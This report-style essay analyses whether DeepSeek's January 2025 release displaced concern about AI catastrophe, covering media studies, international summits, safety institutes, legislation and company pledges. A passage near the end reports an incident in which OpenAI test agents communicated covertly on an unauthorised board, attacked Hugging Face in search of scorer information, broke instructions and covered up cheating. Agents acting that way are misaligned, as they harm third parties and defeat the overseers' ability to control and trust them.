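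The two groups of activists responded almost equally to the outside news, but supporters of AI kept discussing it for longer. Their posting peaked about a day and a half later and fell more slowly. Opponents of AI are the most likely to post about its harms, so if DeepSeek drew them away from their usual subjects, the effect seems to have been brief. But many of them may have been more concerned about art or jobs than about extinction, and the study did not record what else they posted.

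The direct response and the spread through the network were hardly related, so a large reaction on the day did not guarantee a long conversation. The researchers applied the same method to engineers' posts about the "No Kings" political rally of June 2025, which fell almost entirely on one day. Engineers passed the DeepSeek news on to one another much more, and R₀, which measures this spread, was 1.27 for DeepSeek and 0.001 for the rally.

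These estimates are rough. Starter packs over-represent prominent accounts, and the model counts anyone who returns to the subject after a break as a new participant, which overstated the number of participants in one group by a factor of 2.4. The estimates also have no margins of error, so small differences in R₀ may not be meaningful.

### Reddit, and how fast the talk faded

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products. They used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned and whether its author liked them, and checked samples by hand. For each DeepSeek release, they compared the 25 days before with the 25 days after. Posts that mentioned DeepSeek and no other company's models rose from 119 before R1 to 2,253 after, a 19-fold increase.

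The count of 119 was itself high, because those 25 days began with the release of V3 on 26 December. The 25 days before the release had only 17 such posts. V3, whose training cost later frightened investors, therefore increased discussion roughly sevenfold when it first appeared, but the numbers were so small that few people outside these forums would have noticed.

Together, the two studies show that the burst was short, though neither gives a half-life. On Bluesky, posts about DeepSeek were back to a low, flat level by early March, and no later event up to August 2026 produced a comparable peak. On Reddit, 136 posts mentioned DeepSeek and no other company in the 25 days before it released V3.1 in August 2025, close to the number before R1.

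That is enough to choose between the recovery curves in the earlier example for a displaced story. Under the slow curve, in which attention falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t)^0.6, Reddit would still have had roughly 400 extra posts in those 25 days of summer. Under weekly halving or the steeper power law, it would have had few or none. The count of 136 fits the faster curves much better, so a story that DeepSeek displaced should have regained most of its lost attention within about a month. Front pages may have behaved differently, but stories usually fade from them sooner than from enthusiasts' forums.

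### What the coverage was about

Little of the discussion of DeepSeek seems to have been about catastrophic risks. On Reddit, the share of posts hostile to the company's models rose by 16 percentage points after R1, the largest such shift after any release that Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied in detail. Most of the anger came from people who could not get the app to work. Other growing themes were comparisons with OpenAI's models, running R1 on one's own computer, privacy, and the model's refusal to discuss subjects that are politically sensitive in China. None of the themes that grew most were about AI escaping control or killing people. The researchers would have had trouble finding such a theme, though, because they asked their software how people "perceive and use" AI models and chose forums devoted to particular products.

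News coverage shows a similar pattern. Parkin (2025), in *Media Insights*, an analysis by the public relations company Agility, counted about 70,000 mentions of DeepSeek worldwide, nearly 20,000 of them in the United States. It sorted the coverage into five themes:

- the upset to the AI industry
- the model's low cost
- the effect on financial markets
- the free release of the model
- DeepSeek's own problems, such as outages and doubts about security

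The counts are not reliable. Parkin dated more than 63,000 of the mentions to Sunday 26 January, the day before the crash, and reported a fall in OpenAI's share price, although OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. The list of themes is more credible because it agrees with other accounts. But "security" in that list meant national security or the risks of giving a model away. A search for articles on "AI security" could therefore show a surge that week even if hardly any of them mentioned catastrophe.

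Chinese outlets wrote about ingenuity and national pride, while American outlets wrote about lost share value and a threat to American leadership. Of these analyses, only *中美社交媒体关于DeepSeek的讨论主题识别与对比* (2025), a Chinese comparison of posts on Weibo and X, treats risk and ethics as a separate category. It lists this category as one of five areas in which discussion on the two platforms differed, but the category is so broad that all the posts in it could be about privacy and censorship.

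News coverage of AI already focused on business before DeepSeek, so DeepSeek can't explain much of that focus. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies which found that reporting on AI was mostly positive and mostly about economics. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and found that coverage rose in January 2025, as it had in October 2024. It classed 18.3% of headlines as positive and 5.1% as negative, and strongly slanted headlines favoured opportunity over risk. These figures cover the whole year, so they don't show whether the balance changed in January.

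Some scholars worry that the first interpretation of an event lasts even when it is wrong. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* gives the example of Dolly, the cloned sheep announced in 1997. Reporters turned at once to human cloning, though there was no evidence for it, and many governments soon banned it. The article urges readers to ask what coverage of DeepSeek leaves out, and discusses unproven costs, disputed claims of a breakthrough, privacy and deepfakes. It never mentions catastrophic risk, which suggests the subject was far from people's minds that week.

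### Whether the alarm was justified

Doubts about the alarm appeared within days. On 31 January the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published comments from six of its fellows in *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025). *DeepSeek* reports that sceptics thought the company might have used more computing power and money than it admitted. One fellow, Rush Doshi, distinguished two camps. The "downplayers" believed that DeepSeek had secretly obtained advanced chips, so export controls still mattered. The "hypers" believed that it had found ways to manage with less, or had got around the controls, so the controls were weaker than they looked. Doshi thought it was too early to relax the controls.

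Another fellow, Michael Horowitz, argued that American companies were still ahead but might not gain much from being first, since DeepSeek had built on other companies' models. Sebastian Mallaby had dinner that Monday with machine-learning scientists and found them excited. The academics among them had lacked the money to test their ideas, and cheap training might let them compete again.

None of the six discussed whether cheaper, more widely available AI might be more dangerous. The article's only mention of "safeguards" is in Froman's closing paragraph, which he then revealed DeepSeek's model had written. He had asked the fellows about competition with China, so their silence on safety is not surprising, but it illustrates how the choice of question can keep a subject out of the conversation.

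A year later the sceptics looked largely right about the markets. Tufts University describes a media storm that left investment trends unchanged. The largest American technology companies spent roughly $340 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Nvidia's shares rose well above their earlier level. The cost of running AI was already falling across the industry, so DeepSeek's savings were part of a wider trend. Closed models (those with private weights), most of them American, held about 75% of usage on one large platform after R1 appeared. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that closed models were improving faster than open ones, and attributed this partly to having less computing power.

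The claim that American companies still led "by every available metric" is too sweeping, since Chinese developers had taken users from other makers of open models. Later events are also better evidence about Nvidia's prospects than about Chinese ability, because a developer can stay a few months behind and still be a serious rival. But the American lead had clearly not vanished in a week, and anyone who gave up on safety testing because they thought it had was acting on a false belief.

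### What DeepSeek could have displaced

Nobody seems to have published a weekly count of articles or searches about AI catastrophe for January and February 2025, so there is no direct way to measure how much attention DeepSeek drew away from warnings, by volume or by share.

The closest long-term record of news coverage has only annual figures. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched the Wall Street Journal for articles that contained both an AI term and a risk term. Their share of the Journal's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most steeply after 2022. DeepSeek did not push AI risk in this broad sense out of the Journal's coverage for the year, but an annual figure could hide a drop lasting several weeks. The search may also have picked up articles about risks to investors' money.

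Shen then sorted the articles by subject and matched the subjects to seven kinds of AI risk. Four of these had enough distinct coverage for a daily series, including misinformation and harm to the economy or the environment. There was not enough for a series on the safety and failures of AI systems, the category closest to loss of control. A business newspaper may have published little about catastrophic risk that DeepSeek news could displace.

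In OECD's *AIM*, an automated monitor of news about AI incidents and hazards, these events seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A burst of coverage like DeepSeek's lowers the share of other AI subjects even if the number of stories about them stays the same. Coverage of incidents is also a poor proxy for attention to catastrophic risks. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides incidents into 14 groups, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some gained coverage relative to others.

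The social media studies give some indication of how much people posted about DeepSeek. In the Bluesky group that posted most about it, 21.1% of members did so, averaging 5.75 posts each. That is about 1.2 posts per member over two months, which would not have displaced much other discussion.

On Reddit, discussion of OpenAI grew alongside discussion of DeepSeek. Posts that mentioned only OpenAI's models rose from an average of 88 a day in the 46 days after the release of o1, all of which came before R1, to 109 a day in the 46 days before the release of GPT-4.5, a period that contains the whole DeepSeek burst. Posts about DeepSeek averaged 90 a day in the 25 days after R1. OpenAI's own launches that winter probably explain some of its increase, and discussion of OpenAI might have grown even more without DeepSeek.

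Both clues come from online forums, where displacement should be weakest. Television bulletins had to cut other stories to cover Nvidia on 27 January, but few would otherwise have spent that time on AI catastrophe, so they probably cut mostly politics, sport and other business news.

### Causes that came before DeepSeek

The debate about AI catastrophe had already become much less heated in 2024. Air Street Press, the investor's newsletter mentioned earlier, noticed the change while preparing an annual report on AI and gave reasons unrelated to a Chinese rival. One was that people worried about safety had got part of what they wanted. Britain had set up a government institute to test models, and leading companies gave it or its American counterpart early access. Another was that some frightening forecasts had not come true. AI agents were still too unreliable for most of the misuse people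 had predicted, and fake videos had not wrecked any major election.

The newsletter also cited money and politics. The companies had to attract investors, and they had seen from a strict safety bill in California what regulation might cost them. As Trump's return became more likely, they presented themselves as champions of American strength and allowed military use of their models. Dario Amodei, who had warned Congress about biological weapons in 2023, published a long, optimistic essay in 2024 about what AI could achieve.

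This account fits the fall in concern that YouGov measured before R1. Part of the decline may also have been a sensible response to events. If governments start to test models and early predictions fail, some people will worry less even if nothing has distracted them.

The change of president is the other strong rival explanation. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, so DeepSeek played no part in the repeal. Chatham House described the order as the blueprint for the American approach to AI risk, and without it, government officials had fewer occasions to talk about safety. Stargate then turned the conversation towards how much AI infrastructure America would build. Trump announced it six days before the market crash, so it can't have been a response to the alarm. But it made the alarm more dramatic, because Americans heard that a Chinese company had managed with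 $6 million only a week after hearing that AI needed $500 billion of new infrastructure.

Daily counts could still separate these causes, because the new administration and Stargate were in the news from 21 to 25 January, when DeepSeek was getting little coverage. But the first International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January and should have increased coverage of AI risk, which could hide a drop caused by DeepSeek.

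On present evidence, DeepSeek accounts for none of the measured decline in concern about AI catastrophe. Concern in YouGov's figures fell before the shock and hardly changed across it. DeepSeek may well have displaced some warnings from front pages and broadcasts in late January and February, but nobody has measured how many. People stopped talking about it quickly, which suggests that most of that news space was available again by March. Any longer effect would have had to come from a change in how AI was framed.

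## What governments did with the shock

News that fades within a month can still have a lasting effect if a government makes a decision during that month, because a law or a national plan stays in force until somebody changes it. DeepSeek could therefore have shaped AI policy long after people stopped talking about it. But much of what commentators blame on the shock was under way before January 2025.

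### How a brief shock can leave lasting policy

In the late 1970s John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington to find out why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three streams that usually run separately: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and politics, such as elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives someone the chance to join all three. It usually closes soon, so people do much better if they have a proposal ready before the news breaks.

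Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that policy on subjects such as nuclear power hardly moves for many years and then changes abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Officials can deal with only a few subjects at once, and the groups that benefit from a policy defend it, so pressure for change builds with little result until it overcomes that resistance. The burst of attention leaves behind new laws or agencies, which are also hard to change.

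On this account, the effect of a short shock depends on which decisions are open when it arrives. If a decision is open for d months in every T months, and a shock lasts s months, the chance that they overlap is about (d + s)/T. In an invented example, if a government spends two months settling a plan every two years and a shock lasts one month, the chance is 3/24, or 12.5%. With five such decisions on independent schedules, the chance that the shock overlaps with at least one is 1 − 0.875⁵, or about 49%. A shock that would probably miss any particular decision could therefore easily affect one somewhere.

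Several AI policy decisions were still open in early 2025. A new American president had just ordered an AI plan, EU officials were drafting a code of practice for the largest models, and California's legislators were starting again after the governor vetoed an AI safety bill.

A brief period of public attention can also favour caution, and Britain's response in 2023 is the clearest case of one having a lasting effect. During the alarm of that spring, the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the world's first AI safety institute. It then held the first summit on AI safety. By the end of 2024, American concern about extinction had dropped by ten points, but the institute was still testing models.

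### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The first three international government summits on AI show how the official agenda moved. Their declarations are available in full in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) and, for Paris, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada.

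| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Main agenda | Misuse and loss of control of the most capable models | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance |
| Gravest danger in the text | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", including AI that evades human oversight | Risks "to information integrity" |
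| United States and Britain | Both agreed | Both agreed | Both refused |
| China | Agreed | Not among the signatories | Agreed |
| Rival named | No | No | No |

The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "risk" or "risks" 17 times, and the Paris statement, which is somewhat shorter, uses it once. The Seoul summit, held between the two, doesn't fit a steady decline. Its Korean hosts dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusivity, but the ministers' statement is more specific about catastrophe than anything from Bletchley. It covers AI that helps terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that deceives people or copies itself without permission. The ministers also planned to work out before the Paris summit at what point such risks would become severe.

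Governments did not take up that work in Paris. The summit statement only "notes" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, and it omits the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley for this purpose. Wildeford (2025) described the report in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* as 298 pages by 100 experts and noted that France had supported it. The organisers gave it a side event. Transformer reported in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that they had literally pushed it into a back room, and that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for President Macron, had dismissed existential risk as "science fiction".

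Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended the summit, gives a similar account in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Companies and research groups presented their safety work in hotels around the city because the official programme had no room for it. All three accounts come from people who wanted the summit to be about safety, so their disappointment is unsurprising, but they agree on the facts and the statement supports them. Ó hÉigeartaigh also noticed that discussion of AI's present harms was muted, which counts against the idea that the French had merely shifted attention from distant dangers to nearer ones.

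The British government complained that the statement did too little on "harder questions around national security". By that account, Britain refused to sign partly because the statement covered danger too little, even though the refusal looks like part of the same retreat.

### What JD Vance said, and whom he said it to

Vice President JD Vance told the leaders in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned against "authoritarian regimes" that steal AI and export cheap, subsidised technology. Most listeners would have taken this to mean China, but he never names China or DeepSeek in the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The laws he attacked were the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy rules. The Los Angeles Times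 emphasised this criticism in its headline, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

Vance also made an argument against safety rules that did not depend on foreign competition. He said the companies asking for regulation are often the ones already ahead, so governments should ask whom a safety rule really benefits. According to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, posted by the user lmmx (2025), he ended more mildly than the speech's best-known line suggests, accepting that some safety concerns remained but wanting governments to focus on the opportunity.

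Vance's speech can't have shaped the summit's statement. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that officials were circulating the text on 7 February, four days before he spoke, and Transformer found the final version identical to a draft it had leaked the week before. American pressure behind the scenes may have had an effect. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement mentions the UN and the environment but not existential risk. If the report was accurate, the French ignored two of the three demands and had already left out existential risk before the United States asked.

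### What France had planned before DeepSeek

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* is right that the summit's change of name signalled a turn towards adopting AI, but DeepSeek did not cause the change. The leaders in Seoul had already used the new name on 21 May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1, when they wrote that they looked forward to meeting again at "the upcoming AI Action Summit" in France.

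The agenda for France's AI summit took shape in 2024. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) reports that France had already given frontier risks a lower priority by July. More than 800 people joined preparatory groups that began meeting that summer, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. In November France sent its EU partners a note, *AI Action Summit* (Council of the EU, 2024), with the summit's five themes and its three main planned results, on open AI, sustainable AI and global governance. The note lists misinformation, bias, malicious use and the digital divide among the risks of AI but does not mention catastrophe. All three planned results appear in some form in the summit's February 2025 statement.

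Competition did influence France, but the rivals were American. Pouget describes an official French commission that dismissed the gravest risks largely as hype and suspected the United States of using them to justify rules that would keep AI development in the hands of the dominant companies, most of them American. Vance made almost the same argument about safety rules and incumbents in Paris, but to benefit the United States.

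Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces France's change of position to 2023. France had earlier proposed bringing general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as GPT-4) under the EU's AI Act. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them, so that European companies could make their mark in the "global race of AI". Mistral, a French AI company founded in the meantime, had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. If a competitive news shock changed French policy, it was probably the launch of ChatGPT.

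DeepSeek may still have affected what politicians said and promised in Paris. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced €200 billion for Europe as a whole. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) quotes her saying that Europe could "truly lead the race" by applying AI in industry. A Chinese company that seemed to have caught up cheaply made such hopes more believable. But governments need more than two weeks to arrange investments this large, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek increased the amounts.

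### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Many people saw this as another retreat. Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*). In its press release, the government also announced a new team on criminal misuse.

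The institute gave up work on present harms. Fortune (2025) reported that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though Kraus notes that in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had focused on security from the start. Ministers did not weaken their written position on catastrophic risk. A statement to Parliament on 24 February, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, accepted that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. It cited the International AI Safety Report, which the French had put in a back room within the previous two weeks.

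The same statement promised tests of AI models "wherever they come from, open or closed". That would cover DeepSeek's models, though the passage names no company or country.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This change went further, adding a duty, quoted by Kraus, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which has nothing to do with safety. But the centre kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it also had to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. That autumn it reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. An American agency has an interest in finding Chinese models unsafe, but rivalry had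 also given it a reason to test for a real danger, which is an example of spillover inside a government.

### Washington's plan and the failed ban on state laws

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed an order that gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan. Few people had noticed R1 by then, so the order was probably not a response to it. The consultation that followed ran until mid-March, while the shock was still fresh. OpenAI's submission, which contained the warning about Chinese ambitions for 2030, cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. This is an example of Kingdon's mechanism. OpenAI already wanted lighter regulation, and the news allowed it to present lighter regulation as a way to protect that lead.

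The resulting plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July. It opens by placing the United States in a race for global dominance, and it names China repeatedly. Kraus quotes its statement that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy". Yet the plan also recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, tests of the most capable models for national security risks, and better screening against engineered pathogens. By Kraus's account, its cuts mostly concern other subjects. It recommends removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

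A commission that advises Congress on China had already proposed a Manhattan Project for advanced AI in autumn 2024. DeepSeek probably made the language of this administration's plan easier to defend, but the plan would most likely have been about winning anyway.

The attempt to ban state AI laws shows that a proposal can fail even when it is prepared in advance and political conditions favor it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had called for a moratorium on new AI regulation in May 2024. A year later, the House of Representatives put a version into a tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The clause mentioned no rival, but its supporters argued that fifty sets of state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China.

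On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Opponents talked mostly about protecting children, artists and consumers, and many Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Catastrophic risk had little to do with the vote, but because the ban covered almost every kind of AI law, defeating it also saved laws on catastrophic risk that most of the coalition had never thought about. Trump returned to the idea in December with an executive order that describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and sets up a task force to challenge state laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, so those laws stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

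### The G7, India and the problem of counting words

At their June 2025 summit in Canada, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers had included tests for biological threats and for models that replicate themselves. Kraus found that the main concerns in the new statement were strain on power grids and the risk of exclusion from the technological revolution. He attributes the change mainly to the Trump administration, but also to geopolitical competition, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success. He treats DeepSeek as one part of the competition with China.

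India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its themes were people, planet and progress. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven working areas, which made it more prominent than in Paris but still a small part of a programme mainly about development. Wildeford had predicted after Paris that India would take much the same approach as France, and he was right about the choice of themes.

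| Official step | Rival in the text | What existed before the alarm of 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | The name, the themes and the planned results |
| UK institute's new name, February 2025 | None in the statement's passage on testing | The institute, with a focus on security according to its chair |
| Ban on state laws, House version of May 2025 | None in the clause itself | A think tank's proposal |
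| US institute's new name, June 2025 | Foreign adversaries | The institute |
| G7 statement, June 2025 | None that Kraus reports | No known draft |
| US action plan, July 2025 | China | The order to write it |
| India summit, February 2026 | None in its themes | Nothing |

If an international declaration doesn't mention a rival, that is weak evidence that rivalry didn't matter, because every signatory has to accept the text. China signed the Paris statement, and it would hardly have signed one that called it a threat. A national plan needs only one government's approval, so we should expect Washington's own documents to describe AI as a race more often than joint ones do. Speeches reveal more about the role of rivalry than either kind of document.

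Word counts from legislative records could show whether talk of China displaced talk of the dangers of AI. Nobody seems to have published counts of "AI safety", "existential" and "China" from before and after DeepSeek. Stanford University's AI Index found 21% more mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024 than in 2023, but that total doesn't separate safety from other topics.

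Even the right count could mislead, because it depends on wording. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* describes the Bletchley Declaration as a call to address potential existential risks, among other things, but the governments used the word "catastrophic" and never "existential". The two institutes' new names would also distort a count of "AI safety". Before 2025, every mention of either institute added one to that count. Mentions under the new names added nothing, so the count would have fallen even if legislators had discussed the institutes as often as before.

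### What lasted through the low point

Most of the measures that governments had already enacted or funded survived 2025. A new edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, a year after the previous one was poorly received in Paris. The report did not depend on a summit host's approval, because Britain provided the secretariat and the countries behind it had agreed to a continuing process. Several new safety bodies also appeared in France, India and China around the time of the Paris summit. Wildeford pointed out that they were mainly joint programmes of existing organisations, without much new money, so they may be safety institutes mostly in name.

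The EU's AI Act, which Parliament and the member states approved in 2024, set 2 August 2025 as the start date for duties on general-purpose models, and the duties took effect that day. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The code of practice that the EU finished in July 2025 tells developers how to comply, and it covers both biological weapons and loss of control. The duties took effect on schedule in a year when the Swedish prime minister asked for a pause in the Act and the American government lobbied against it. That same year, the Commission withdrew a law on liability for harm from AI that was still only a proposal. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, although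 the law had set a date for those too.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, have independent auditors check their compliance, and be able to shut the models down. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The new law requires less than SB 1047 would have, since the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistle-blowers, but the law doesn't specify what precautions they must take.

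New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

The timing of these laws fits poorly with the simple theory that governments lost interest after DeepSeek. SB 1047 failed four months before DeepSeek, and the two weaker laws passed in the months after it. Expert groups and determined legislators kept working on the subject without much help from the public. The laws may also have passed because they required so little. Companies that had fought SB 1047 had fewer reasons to fight a law that mainly made them publish what many of them were already writing.

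### Promises that depend on the company

Companies kept their voluntary promises in early 2025 better than one might expect. In Seoul, 16 companies had agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, frameworks for managing severe risks. Wildeford noted that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI all made new commitments in time, during the weeks when DeepSeek was in the news. The prominent exception was Mistral, which published nothing, and he was struck that hardly anybody seemed to care. Companies had also pledged in 2024 to limit AI's risks to elections, but they did not replace that pledge when it expired at the end of the year.

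The most important reversal came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. According to Semafor, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge therefore no longer applied when competition made it hardest to keep, which is when a promise is supposed to hold, though Anthropic could argue that a pause by one company would only let a less careful one overtake it. The change did not require a sudden shock, since DeepSeek's had come more than a year earlier.

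California's SB 53 was already in force, but it did not prevent developers from weakening their own safety policies. The law requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, but lets the developer rewrite that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. European law constrains developers more, because they can't remove the duty to reduce systemic risk by editing their own documents.

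Laws and standing bodies seem to depend less on attention than promises do, mainly because someone has to organise an effort to end them. Those who wanted to block state laws needed a majority in the Senate and got one vote, while Anthropic could change its promise without anyone else's agreement. An executive order falls somewhere in between, and Biden's order on AI lasted until the first day of the next presidency.

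This protection covers only laws that have already passed. France came close to removing the rules on general-purpose models from the AI Act in 2023, while the text was still being negotiated. Sweden's request for a pause in 2025, after the Act had passed, did not stop those rules from taking effect. Enforcement also needs continuing support, because a parliament can cut a safety institute's budget without abolishing it, and a prosecutor can decline to bring a case, without any vote that the public would notice.

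## Why concern grew in 2026 despite strong Chinese models

In July 2026 a second Chinese company released a model close to the best American ones, and American share indices fell about as far as they had over DeepSeek. Yet in August the Existential Risk Observatory found that more Americans named AI as a possible cause of extinction than in any of its earlier surveys. By the end of September 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. This suggests that news of strong Chinese models does not reliably make people forget the dangers of AI.

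### Kimi K3 and the markets

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It came third on a combined index of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights. Journalists already called such an event a "DeepSeek moment". Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, asked whether this was one, while International Business Times' *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets* said the DeepSeek moment had happened again.

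*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) tested that comparison. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured the change in closing prices from 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1 and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
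| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies lost the most. Taboga attributes this to the different economic news in the two releases. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. Investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. Moonshot charged $15 against OpenAI's $30, and K3 used so many tokens that running the full set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's model. Investors therefore learned from K3's release that there was one more good supplier at roughly the going price, which was worst for the other Chinese developers selling similar models.

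Taboga doesn't claim that either model caused these falls. Both windows were in an earnings season, and the second also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares. The timing is another reason for doubt. 象先志 (2026), in the column *月之暗面带来“第三次冲击”* ("Moonshot brings a 'third shock'"), reports that the Philadelphia index lost 4.29% on 16 July alone, about three-quarters of the two-day fall. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* dates the release to 17 July, presumably by Beijing time. If that is right, K3 came out no earlier than noon in New York on the 16th, after part of the fall. Zhipu's shares lost 28.5% on the 17th, so they had already lost about 9% the day before. 象先志 sees K3 as a new reason for a sell-off that had already begun.

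The matching indices therefore probably overstate how alike the two shocks were. They are also weak evidence about public attention. DeepSeek reached people who never read about AI partly because Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in American history, and editors had no comparable figure to report for K3. Nobody seems to have counted how many people talked about K3.

### The Hugging Face break-in

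In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. AI catastrophe had lacked one because most warnings described something that had not happened. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was an actual event with a date, a named victim and a culprit.

While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, they attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's technical report on the incident. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mostly looking for information on how the test's scorer worked, rather than the answers.

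The public had not seen a large group of AI agents coordinate an attack on a real company that nobody had told them to attack. Even Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of AI doom, accepts that the agents communicated in secret, broke their instructions and covered up cheating. The sceptics see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still think such tools could do terrible damage.

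The break-in could easily have dropped out of the news, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, the day K3 was released, when the attackers were still unknown. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and the full reports came five weeks later. Eisensee and Strömberg found that natural disasters seldom stay on the evening news for more than a day. Floods seldom get worse after the coverage ends, but this story did, because each investigation found something more alarming than the last. Competing news probably does less to displace coverage of a danger when new findings about it keep coming out.

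### The warnings of September

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on X. He said the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Bode's *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) points out that he was 27 and had spent only four months at Anthropic.

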